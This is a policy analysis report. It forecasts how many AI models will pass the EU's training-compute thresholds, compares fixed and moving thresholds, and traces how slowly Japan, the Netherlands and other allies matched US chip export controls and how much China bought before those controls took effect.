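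Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90 per cent of it went into models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, and most of the rest into models between ten and a hundred times smaller. Earlier years were similar, so they assumed the pattern would continue. They also assumed that the largest run would take between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. Their program drew models at random from each size band until the band's compute ran out, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

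| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two forecasts are running totals, while the last counts only one year's models. Counting only new models in 2028, the median forecast is that 48 will pass 10^25 FLOP and 15 will be within a factor of ten of the largest.

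Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90 per cent intervals. They had built the model using data from those same years, so this is weaker support than it seems. Their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is a better test, and it was close to Epoch's count of 24. However, they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the actual one.

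Epoch's projection, published a month later, covers models above 10^26 FLOP. It starts with investment in the largest training run and adds trends in chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of notable models released each year. The median is about 30 models by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same Epoch database, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The forecasts then diverge, with Epoch projecting about 80 models by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch's slow and fast scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528.

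In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. That fits Kumar and Manning's projected rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later. Progress past 10^26 FLOP looked slower. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, while Kumar and Manning expected seven models to do so by the end of the year and Epoch expected about ten. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall, since Epoch had to infer many models' compute from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests.

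If Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is right, there are about two models above the threshold for each of the 38 people in the AI Office's safety team. The true workload is smaller because some of the models are not on sale in the EU and the older ones are exempt until August 2027. A developer may also use the same safety framework for several models, and the 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers.

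Even so, the number of developers could soon exceed what the rules were designed for. In a statement published in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They wrote the chapter for companies at the frontier, and its duties may be excessive for a company whose model only matches the best models of 2023.

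The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September about updating it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

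According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that would cut the number of covered models at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But when frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 months of growth, and the EU took almost twice that long to make its first threshold enforceable.

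### Capable models below the threshold

Raising the threshold would do nothing about models that are small but capable. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted for this reason. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her case. Thresholds assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk, but in her view the relationship is unstable and can reverse, so a model trained with more compute may be less risky than one trained with less. Thresholds also don't account for what developers and users do with a model after training.

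DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, illustrates her concern. Epoch estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold. Yet it outscored Grok-3, which xAI had trained seven months earlier with about 120 times as much compute, on the benchmark index that Scher used. Extra computation at run time may explain some of the gap, and Grok-3 was unusually inefficient for its size. Even so, a regulator who looked only at training compute would have examined Grok-3 but not V3.2-Exp, which scored higher.

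Distillation is one way to produce such models. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, which makes distillation look like a huge efficiency gain.

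Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because someone must first train the large model. If the model's developer is within the regulator's reach, officials can examine the capability before it spreads. They can't if the developer ignores the rules or is in a country without any. Examining the original model also places no duties on the companies that copy it.

A developer can use extra computation at run time to get better answers without a large model, either by having the model reason for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered straight away, but only 10^24 if it could make up the difference at run time. The EU's threshold and the revoked American one both count only training compute, so neither would count the computation added at run time.

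However, users pay for run-time computation with every answer. A company serving millions of customers this way would need many chips, so chip export controls could still limit it. Those controls would do little against someone who needed the model for a single dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, and could afford to run it for a few days.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Hooker's criticism is strongest against a fixed number. Efficiency gains let small developers match older models with less compute, but as Ho explains, they also raise the level of capability that a developer can reach with the compute it already has. A company with a hundred times more chips than DeepSeek can adopt DeepSeek's published methods and train a more capable model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements work better in larger runs, the company with the most compute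 gains the most from them. New capabilities should still tend to appear first in the largest training runs, and a threshold that rises with those runs can cover them.

In Kumar and Manning's version of such a threshold, the regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and cover any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. Had the EU agreed on this formula in December 2023, the threshold would have started at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and, on the trend, risen to about 3.7 × 10^26 by August 2026, with no further vote. The number of newly covered models would have stayed near 15 a year. Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* uses another moving definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

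The largest training run does not always produce the best new model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. A narrow band around the largest run could miss a model like that. A wider band would be less likely to miss one but would cover more models. Extending the band from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 30 raises Kumar and Manning's median from about 15 models a year to between 20 and 24.

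A moving threshold also stops covering old dangers sooner than a fixed one. Suppose that a frontier model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If efficiency triples every year and the frontier grows fivefold, the compute needed for that ability falls 15-fold a year relative to the frontier. After about ten months, a developer could reproduce the ability with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute and fall below the moving threshold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, this would take about seven months. If the ability first appeared at the frontier in August 2026, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it for about five and a half years with threefold efficiency growth, or two and a half years with tenfold growth.

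The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold therefore depends on which danger a government is worried about, as Kumar and Manning also point out. For unfamiliar abilities that no one has tested, a moving threshold directs a small staff to the right models. A fixed threshold fits better for a known ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because the ability stays just as dangerous when the frontier moves on. A government could use both, with light reporting duties above a fixed threshold and full examinations near the frontier. Neither would cover a small model that has a known dangerous ability but was trained with too little compute to reach either threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, but officials first have to notice it.

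A moving threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, and developers have become more secretive about this. If one company understated its compute, the threshold would be too low for everyone else. A developer planning a six-month training run also could not be sure at the start whether the law would cover the finished model. A fixed number avoids both problems, which helps explain why legislators in the EU, South Korea, California and New York all chose one.

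## How long do allies take to match American chip controls?

Chip controls depend much more on other governments than training compute thresholds do, because a government can enforce a threshold in its own market without waiting for anyone else. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan took nine and a half months to bring similar equipment rules into force, and the Netherlands took almost eleven. The Dutch followed a later American update within four months, but the two governments still disagree about older machines and about servicing those already in China.

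Most of the controls that allies have matched cover chipmaking equipment, since the Foreign Direct Product Rule already covers finished AI chips made abroad. The United States has more trouble controlling machines that foreign companies build mostly from foreign parts. A country with enough of those machines can eventually make its own AI chips without needing an export licence.

### The first round, from October 2022

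The United States consulted its main allies but imposed its October 2022 chip controls alone. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons for this. Chinese chipmakers were already buying equipment as fast as they could, and the United States wanted to show that it would bear the same costs it was asking of others.

American negotiators wanted Japan and the Netherlands to keep their companies from developing replacements for the American equipment that China could no longer buy, and to end exports of advanced lithography machines to China. In 2019 companies from the two countries held more than 99 per cent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that project a circuit pattern onto silicon.

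| Date | Step | Months since the American rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States issues its controls | 0 |
| Late January 2023 | The three governments reach an understanding | 3.7 |
| 8 March 2023 | Dutch minister announces controls to parliament | 5.0 |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan publishes draft rules | 5.7 |
| 23 May 2023 | Japan issues final rules | 7.5 |
| 30 June 2023 | Netherlands publishes its rules | 8.7 |
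| 23 July 2023 | Japanese rules take effect | 9.5 |
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch rules take effect | 10.8 |
| 31 December 2023 | Last Dutch licences for the newly controlled machines run out | 14.8 |

Diplomacy accounts for less than two-fifths of either country's delay, and rulemaking and notice account for the rest. Japan's trade ministry took public comments on its draft until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the final rules, shows that exporters then had two months before the rules took effect. The Dutch also gave two months' notice. In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister said this would give companies "the time they need to adapt".

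ASML, the Dutch lithography company, needed licences to export its best deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print fine lines by shining light through a layer of water. These machines are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) lists the NXT:2000i and all later immersion models as the models covered.

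Those sales continued after September. ASML told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the Dutch authorities had licensed it to keep shipping the machines until the end of the year. Shortly before the year ended, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence covering two of the newest models. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reported that this affected a small number of Chinese customers. For the other Chinese customers, the Dutch delay was closer to 15 months than 11.

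The delay mattered more for equipment already on sale than for equipment that foreign companies still had to develop. CSIS judged that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Developing the replacements would have cost foreign companies billions of dollars, so they were unlikely to get far before their own governments acted. Deep ultraviolet machines were available immediately, and Chinese companies stocked up while they could. There was no delay for extreme ultraviolet machines, because the Dutch government had stopped licensing their export to China in 2019.

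### Later rounds

In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older, mid-range ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that the United States acted unilaterally, arguing that the machines contain some American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing on 7 September 2024, almost 11 months after the American announcement and one day after announcing that it would.

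That delay did less harm than its length suggests. The United States already required a licence to sell the two machines to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories, so those factories gained little from slow Dutch rulemaking. Other factories could go on buying until September 2024, when ASML began to need a Dutch licence. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirms that the company would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government promised to assess each application individually, so the rule is not a ban.

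The third round was much quicker. The United States updated its rules on 2 December 2024, and the Netherlands published an expanded list on 15 January 2025. *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that the additions included optical and electron-beam systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. The list took effect on 1 April, four months after the American update.

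The official notice, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), suggests why the government could move faster. It replaced the annex of an existing order, which is simpler than creating a new control. Only a few Dutch companies export the equipment, and officials had involved them in the preparations. The government still waited until April to give the industry time, and licences granted before that date stayed valid until they expired.

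Controls on servicing took longer to match. The American rules of October 2022 required Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, but the Dutch and Japanese rules had no such restriction. Fortune (2024) reported in April 2024 that the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from repairing machines it had sold in China. That September, the Dutch government began to require a licence for spare parts and software updates for machines that had come under export control since their sale, according to Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions*. This was 23 months after the American rule, and the Dutch could still grant the licences.

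Sales and servicing of DUV machines both remain in dispute in December 2026. American legislators want a near-total stop, and their proposed MATCH Act would press allies to adopt it. In April, the chairman of the House China committee said that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

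Controls on servicing may matter more than controls on new sales. China has over 300 ASML machines in operation, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and without maintenance from ASML, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. If that estimate is right, a late agreement on servicing could still undo some of the damage from late controls on sales, because the machines Chinese companies stockpiled also need maintenance.

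### What allied laws lack

Allied rules match the American ones less closely than their effective dates suggest. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (March 2025) compares the legal powers behind the rules.

| Type of control | How the United States uses it | What its allies can do |
|---|---|---|
| By product | Requires licences for listed chips and equipment | All can list products, including some that no international agreement covers |
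| By buyer | Names companies such as Huawei on an Entity List and requires licences for sales to them | EU states have no such list and must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| By use | Requires licences for otherwise unrestricted goods that would help make advanced chips in China | Most can act only on weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| By service | Requires Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China | Can act only on weapons of mass destruction |
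| On foreign-made goods | Extends its controls to goods made abroad with American technology | None has a meaningful equivalent |

Some of these gaps were obvious from the start. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not. Japanese law also does not restrict the resale of licensed equipment from its first destination, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The ministry can only ask the exporter to agree to report such sales.

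International lists are a slow substitute. The Wassenaar Arrangement adds a product only if every member agrees, and usually only once a year. CSIS found that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. Agreement on controls aimed at China is unrealistic because Russia is a member, and the founding document forbids members to direct the arrangement against any one state. Like-minded members have begun to coordinate outside it, an approach informally called "Wassenaar minus one".

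EU member states hold most of the power over export controls on semiconductor technology, which CSIS says the Union itself cannot require. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, lets each state restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used that article in 2023. Its order covers only exports from the Netherlands, so American negotiators who want the same control on German equipment must also persuade Germany.

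### Powers and political will

CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers explains only part of the allies' delay, and that enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter. The dates mostly support this. Japan issued its 2023 rules under a foreign trade law from 1949, and the Dutch relied on an EU regulation from 2021. Neither government had to wait for parliament to pass a new law, yet both took more than nine months. The Netherlands then needed only four months for the 2025 update, with essentially the same powers. A lack of powers therefore explains very little of the difference, though willingness doesn't explain all of it, because the update was an easier job.

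Legal powers explain more about what the allies control. A Dutch minister cannot blocklist a Chinese company the way American officials can, because the Netherlands has no equivalent of the Entity List. The Dutch government also gives a legal reason for not refusing every Chinese application. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that European export controls must be country-neutral and must judge each application on its merits. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026) contains his written answer.

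That legal limit seems less strict in practice. The Dutch have used the same licensing system to keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. CSIS noted in 2023 that the government could move from individual assessment to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. Outsiders can therefore tell from the published rules when the Dutch licence requirement began, but not how often officials refuse licences. Refusal rates are similarly unclear for Japan, whose rules cover every destination and, according to a Reuters report cited by CSIS, carry no presumption of denial.

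Enforcement capacity probably made little difference to the Dutch delay, because officials had to supervise only a handful of well-known companies that sell very large machines. Capacity matters far more in trading hubs, where thousands of resellers handle servers that fit on a pallet.

CSIS leaves open whether the Japanese and Dutch hesitation came from a lack of will or from poor American diplomacy. This is hard to settle because all three governments kept the terms of their January 2023 understanding secret, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Companies learned what it covered only when the rules were published months later.

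### Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia

Taiwan publicly announced that it would support enforcement of the American rule on foreign-made goods before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to anything. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its support mattered a good deal, but it required no new Taiwanese control. Taiwan also had older rules, outside its export control system, that limited help for the Chinese chip industry.

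In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list of entities to which Taiwanese companies cannot export controlled goods without a permit. Three months earlier, CSIS had found no ally that had publicly imposed such controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020, so Taiwan followed about six years later for Huawei and four and a half for SMIC. The American rule on foreign-made goods covered much of the trade in the meantime.

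South Korea's main contribution to AI hardware is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Soon after October 2022, the United States gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their factories in China. This reduced the cost of the controls to both countries and gave them less reason to object. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment. It said it might exempt South Korea if the country adopted equivalent rules, which it had not done by the time of the CSIS study in March 2025. South Korea does have a law against leaking industrial technology, and has repeatedly used it to stop companies from transferring know-how to China.

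In February 2025 Singapore's government told parliament that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account. It does enforce controls agreed through international arrangements, and it uses its ordinary laws against false declarations. That same month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the sale of servers. Singapore can therefore punish someone who lies about a shipment of Nvidia chips, but a shipment that is declared honestly may break only American law.

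Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice and obtain a permit. This requirement took effect 33 months after the first American chip controls. Here too, the government relied on a power it had held for years, under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

The United States considered these measures insufficient. In November 2026, 16 months after Malaysia's permit rule began, it introduced its own licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion.

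### The AI Diffusion Rule

Allies can match a rule only if it stays in place, and the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, its worldwide licensing scheme, before companies had to comply.

BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies would have had the easiest access to chips. China and other states under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. Almost all other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, were in the middle tier, with limits on how many chips they could import. Ten EU states were in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle one, so the rule divided the EU's single market. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply, so most of the requirements would have applied from 15 May.

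Industry and several partner governments protested. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Kharon, a risk-data company, quotes the bureau as saying that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

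The rescission took another 18 months. Parts of the rule had written earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) into the regulations, and Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" about whether those parts still applied. BIS removed most of the text on 19 November 2026, in the rule that also restricted remote access. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS, which is the agency that allied export control officials normally deal with.

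This was a bad time for a middle-tier government to design a chip rule. A country that built a licensing system around the American tiers in early 2025 would have had to abandon it by the summer, while one that waited for the replacement had nothing to copy for a year and a half. Malaysia did neither, and introduced its permit two months after BIS stopped enforcement.

The confusion over the Diffusion Rule probably affected only rules on where AI chips could go outside China. American controls on chip exports to China stayed in force, though Washington relaxed its licensing policy for H200-class chips in January 2026. The third round of Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment took effect in April 2025, while the Diffusion Rule was still officially pending. There is no direct evidence that any particular ally shelved a measure because of the confusion, so it is a plausible but unproven cause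 of delay.

### Why allied governments hesitate

Trade is the most obvious reason for the delay. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. According to IO+, the company's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by slightly more. The Dutch government also fears that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines and cause ASML to lose the Chinese market permanently.

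The commercial argument has weakened during 2026. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 per cent this year. Demand for AI chips elsewhere helped bring its third-quarter sales to €11.7 billion. With such strong sales in other countries, ASML could absorb the loss of Chinese orders more easily than in 2023.

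Governments also worry about retaliation. During the first round of controls, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this". In July 2023, the month Japan's rules took effect, China announced export curbs on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, which Nordot described as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions. China has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws with effects outside their own territory. Sjoerdsma (2026) told the Dutch parliament that China plans to list foreign organisations and individuals who help apply such laws. A Dutch company that obeyed an American order could therefore face penalties in China, which is a stronger reason for caution than a general threat.

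The strongest Dutch objection is about sovereignty. Sjoerdsma says that his government shares its partners' security concerns about uncontrolled exports, but that each country must decide its own controls. Dutch and German politicians also complain that it is inconsistent for Washington to want ASML to give up business in China while Nvidia sells advanced chips there. In late November 2026 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and by 5 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

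This objection is partly about who issues the licence. After the United States restricted the 1970i and 1980i without Dutch consent, the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same machines. It accepted that their export needed control but took the decision on each sale back from Washington.

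## How much is bought before a rule takes effect?

Chinese companies kept buying chipmaking equipment while the Dutch and Japanese governments prepared their 2023 rules. China's imports of Dutch equipment almost tripled that year, to $7.2 billion. Chinese companies also bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025. These purchases were lawful. Companies made some of them earlier because they feared a ban, but they would have made many of them anyway.

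### Why buyers hurry, and what limits them

Advance buying is the extra buying that happens because a restriction is coming. Suppose a company normally buys 1,000 chips a month and learns that sales will stop in six months. It would have bought 6,000 chips anyway. It also wants the following year's 12,000, but the manufacturer can spare only 500 extra a month. The company ends up with 9,000 chips, of which 3,000 are advance buying. An immediate ban would have stopped all 9,000, so a government that counts only advance buying will underestimate how many chips its delay let through.

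Supply is often the tightest limit, as in this example. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), demand for DUV machines was higher than the company could deliver, particularly in China. Chipmaking machines also take six months to a year to arrive after they are ordered, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). A Chinese company that ordered a machine in late January 2023, when news of the American understanding with Japan and the Netherlands came out, could expect it between late July and the following January. The last Dutch licences ran out at the end of December, so many such orders could arrive in time. If the Dutch had needed only three months to act, hardly any would have arrived in time.

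Buying early also ties up cash in goods that lose value. The price of a given level of AI chip performance falls so quickly that a chip stored for a year loses about a third of its replacement value. A company is better off waiting if it expects chips to be on sale next year, but it may accept the loss if it expects a ban.

### Chipmaking machines in 2023

Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, gives Chinese customs figures for equipment used to make integrated circuits.

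| Exporter | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $2.56 billion | $7.24 billion | +182% |
| Japan | $5.89 billion | $7.52 billion | +28% |
| United States | $2.97 billion | $2.85 billion | −4% |

China imported 176 Dutch lithography machines in 2023, up from 78 in 2022 and 93 in 2021. The average price of Dutch equipment roughly doubled, which suggests buyers were choosing more advanced models.

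The timing suggests that some buyers were hurrying to import equipment before the rules took effect. China's imports from Japan grew fastest in July, when the Japanese rules took effect, and in December. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment reached $1.1 billion in December, almost 1,000 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *China buys near-record $40 bn of chip making gear* (2024). They would have been higher if ASML had not cancelled some shipments at the United States' request.

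However, the increase looks larger because it is measured from a low point in late 2022. Dutch exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 44 per cent in the last quarter of that year, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*. If lithography imports fell by the same proportion, the December 2023 figure was eleven times that of a year earlier but only about six times that of two years earlier. China's total imports of chipmaking machines, on a broader definition than Hsiao's, were nearly $40 billion in 2023, which Quartz notes was below the 2021 figure of more than $41 billion.

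Many of the machines were also late deliveries of earlier orders. ASML told shareholders that over the previous two years its Chinese customers had received significantly fewer systems than they ordered, because worldwide demand exceeded supply. When customers elsewhere postponed their orders in 2023, ASML used those machines to fill the Chinese backlog. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a technology researcher, said that the Dutch government had approved most of November's shipments by the end of 2022 or early 2023 (TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023)). These earlier orders could still have been advance buying, because Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were already stocking up before October 2022.

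*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, shows little sign of a dip in Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Spending should have dipped if Chinese companies had mainly brought forward purchases from that year. China spent $38 billion with the five largest equipment makers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Its share of the number of immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. This looks more like a long build-up of Chinese factories than a rush to beat one deadline, although buyers may also have been expecting further rules.

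The new restrictions would have made only a small part of the 2023 trade illegal. ASML's sales to China were €6.4 billion, and its finance chief said the Dutch and American rules would have affected 10 to 15 per cent of them (*EUV orders jump at ASML* (2024)), or €640 million to €960 million. SCMP's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November* reports that China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines for $762.7 million, or about $48 million each. At that price, prompt rules would have stopped roughly 14 to 22 machines during the year, or fewer if the newest models cost more than the average.

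The older machines may have mattered more. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, after the Dutch restricted them. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese factories could buy without a licence until September 2024, almost tripled that year. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that a factory that officially makes older chips can use these machines to make advanced ones or pass them to another factory. The committee wants much tighter controls, and it did not investigate whether any sales were illegal. Its figures cover how many machines reached China, but not how many were used to make AI chips.

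### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had less network bandwidth than the restricted A100 and H100, so it could sell them to China without a licence. Their arithmetic performance was roughly the same, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

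These sales resulted from both a gap in the original rule, which relied too heavily on bandwidth, and a delay in closing it. The A800 went on sale in November 2022, within weeks of the rule, but BIS didn't restrict it until October 2023, so almost all the sales came after officials could have seen the problem.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts sales in the first quarter of 2023 at about 29,000 A800s and 7,400 H800s, together equivalent to about 16,600 H100s. Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from AI hardware in the year to January 2024, and the two chips brought in about a fifth of its revenue until the ban, according to Epoch AI. If three-fifths of the year's revenue came before the ban, Chinese customers spent about $4.7 billion on the two chips. That would buy 120,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch's estimated prices, depending on the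 mix of chips.

Most of these sales would probably have happened without a pending rule. Nvidia could not meet worldwide demand in 2023, so fear of a ban could not add much to what Chinese companies received, though it did increase their orders. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, were for delivery that year (Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023)). The other $4 billion was for 2024. DatacenterDynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* links the orders to fears of new American restrictions.

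The October 2023 restrictions took effect before Nvidia could fill Chinese companies' orders for 2024. Most of the rule came with 30 days' notice, but a week after its publication Nvidia announced that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately. Chinese companies had more than $5 billion of orders outstanding for 2024 at the time, according to Fortune (2023). Even a month's notice would have let Nvidia ship some of those chips early.

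### The H20

Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip that stayed below the new thresholds, and began shipping it in February 2024. Chinese companies bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents before the United States introduced a licence requirement in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At about $12,000 each, $18 billion would buy 1.5 million H20s, so each counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100. This conversion understates the H20's value for running models, which depends heavily on memory as well as arithmetic.

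Demand for the H20 was high from the start. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips of all kinds to China in 2024. There is little evidence of a rush before the ban. The H20 accounted for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's AI hardware revenue in both 2024 and spring 2025, when H20 sales reached $4.6 billion (Epoch AI). The ban stopped sales before the end of that quarter, so weekly sales were probably a little higher than the share suggests. Even so, advance buying can explain only a small part of the $18 billion.

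An earlier licence requirement could have stopped nearly all of the H20 sales, but how much of the 14 months counts as enforcement lag is less clear. BIS set the 2023 thresholds knowing that slower chips would remain legal. If officials accepted the H20 as safe enough in 2024 and changed their minds in 2025, the sales resulted from where they set the threshold, and faster enforcement would not have prevented them.

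### When Washington relaxed the rules

The United States has deliberately loosened its chip restrictions. It lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, three months after imposing it, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

Neither decision led to large deliveries, because the Chinese government limited imports. It restricted the H20 soon after Washington allowed it again, and sales did not resume. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first, but whether it later recovered is unclear.

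The H200 policy could have had a much larger effect. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. It also describes reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively and sometimes requiring companies to buy a minimum amount of Chinese hardware as well. China could then use H200s to relieve its chip shortage while its own industry grew.

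Six months after the change, deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

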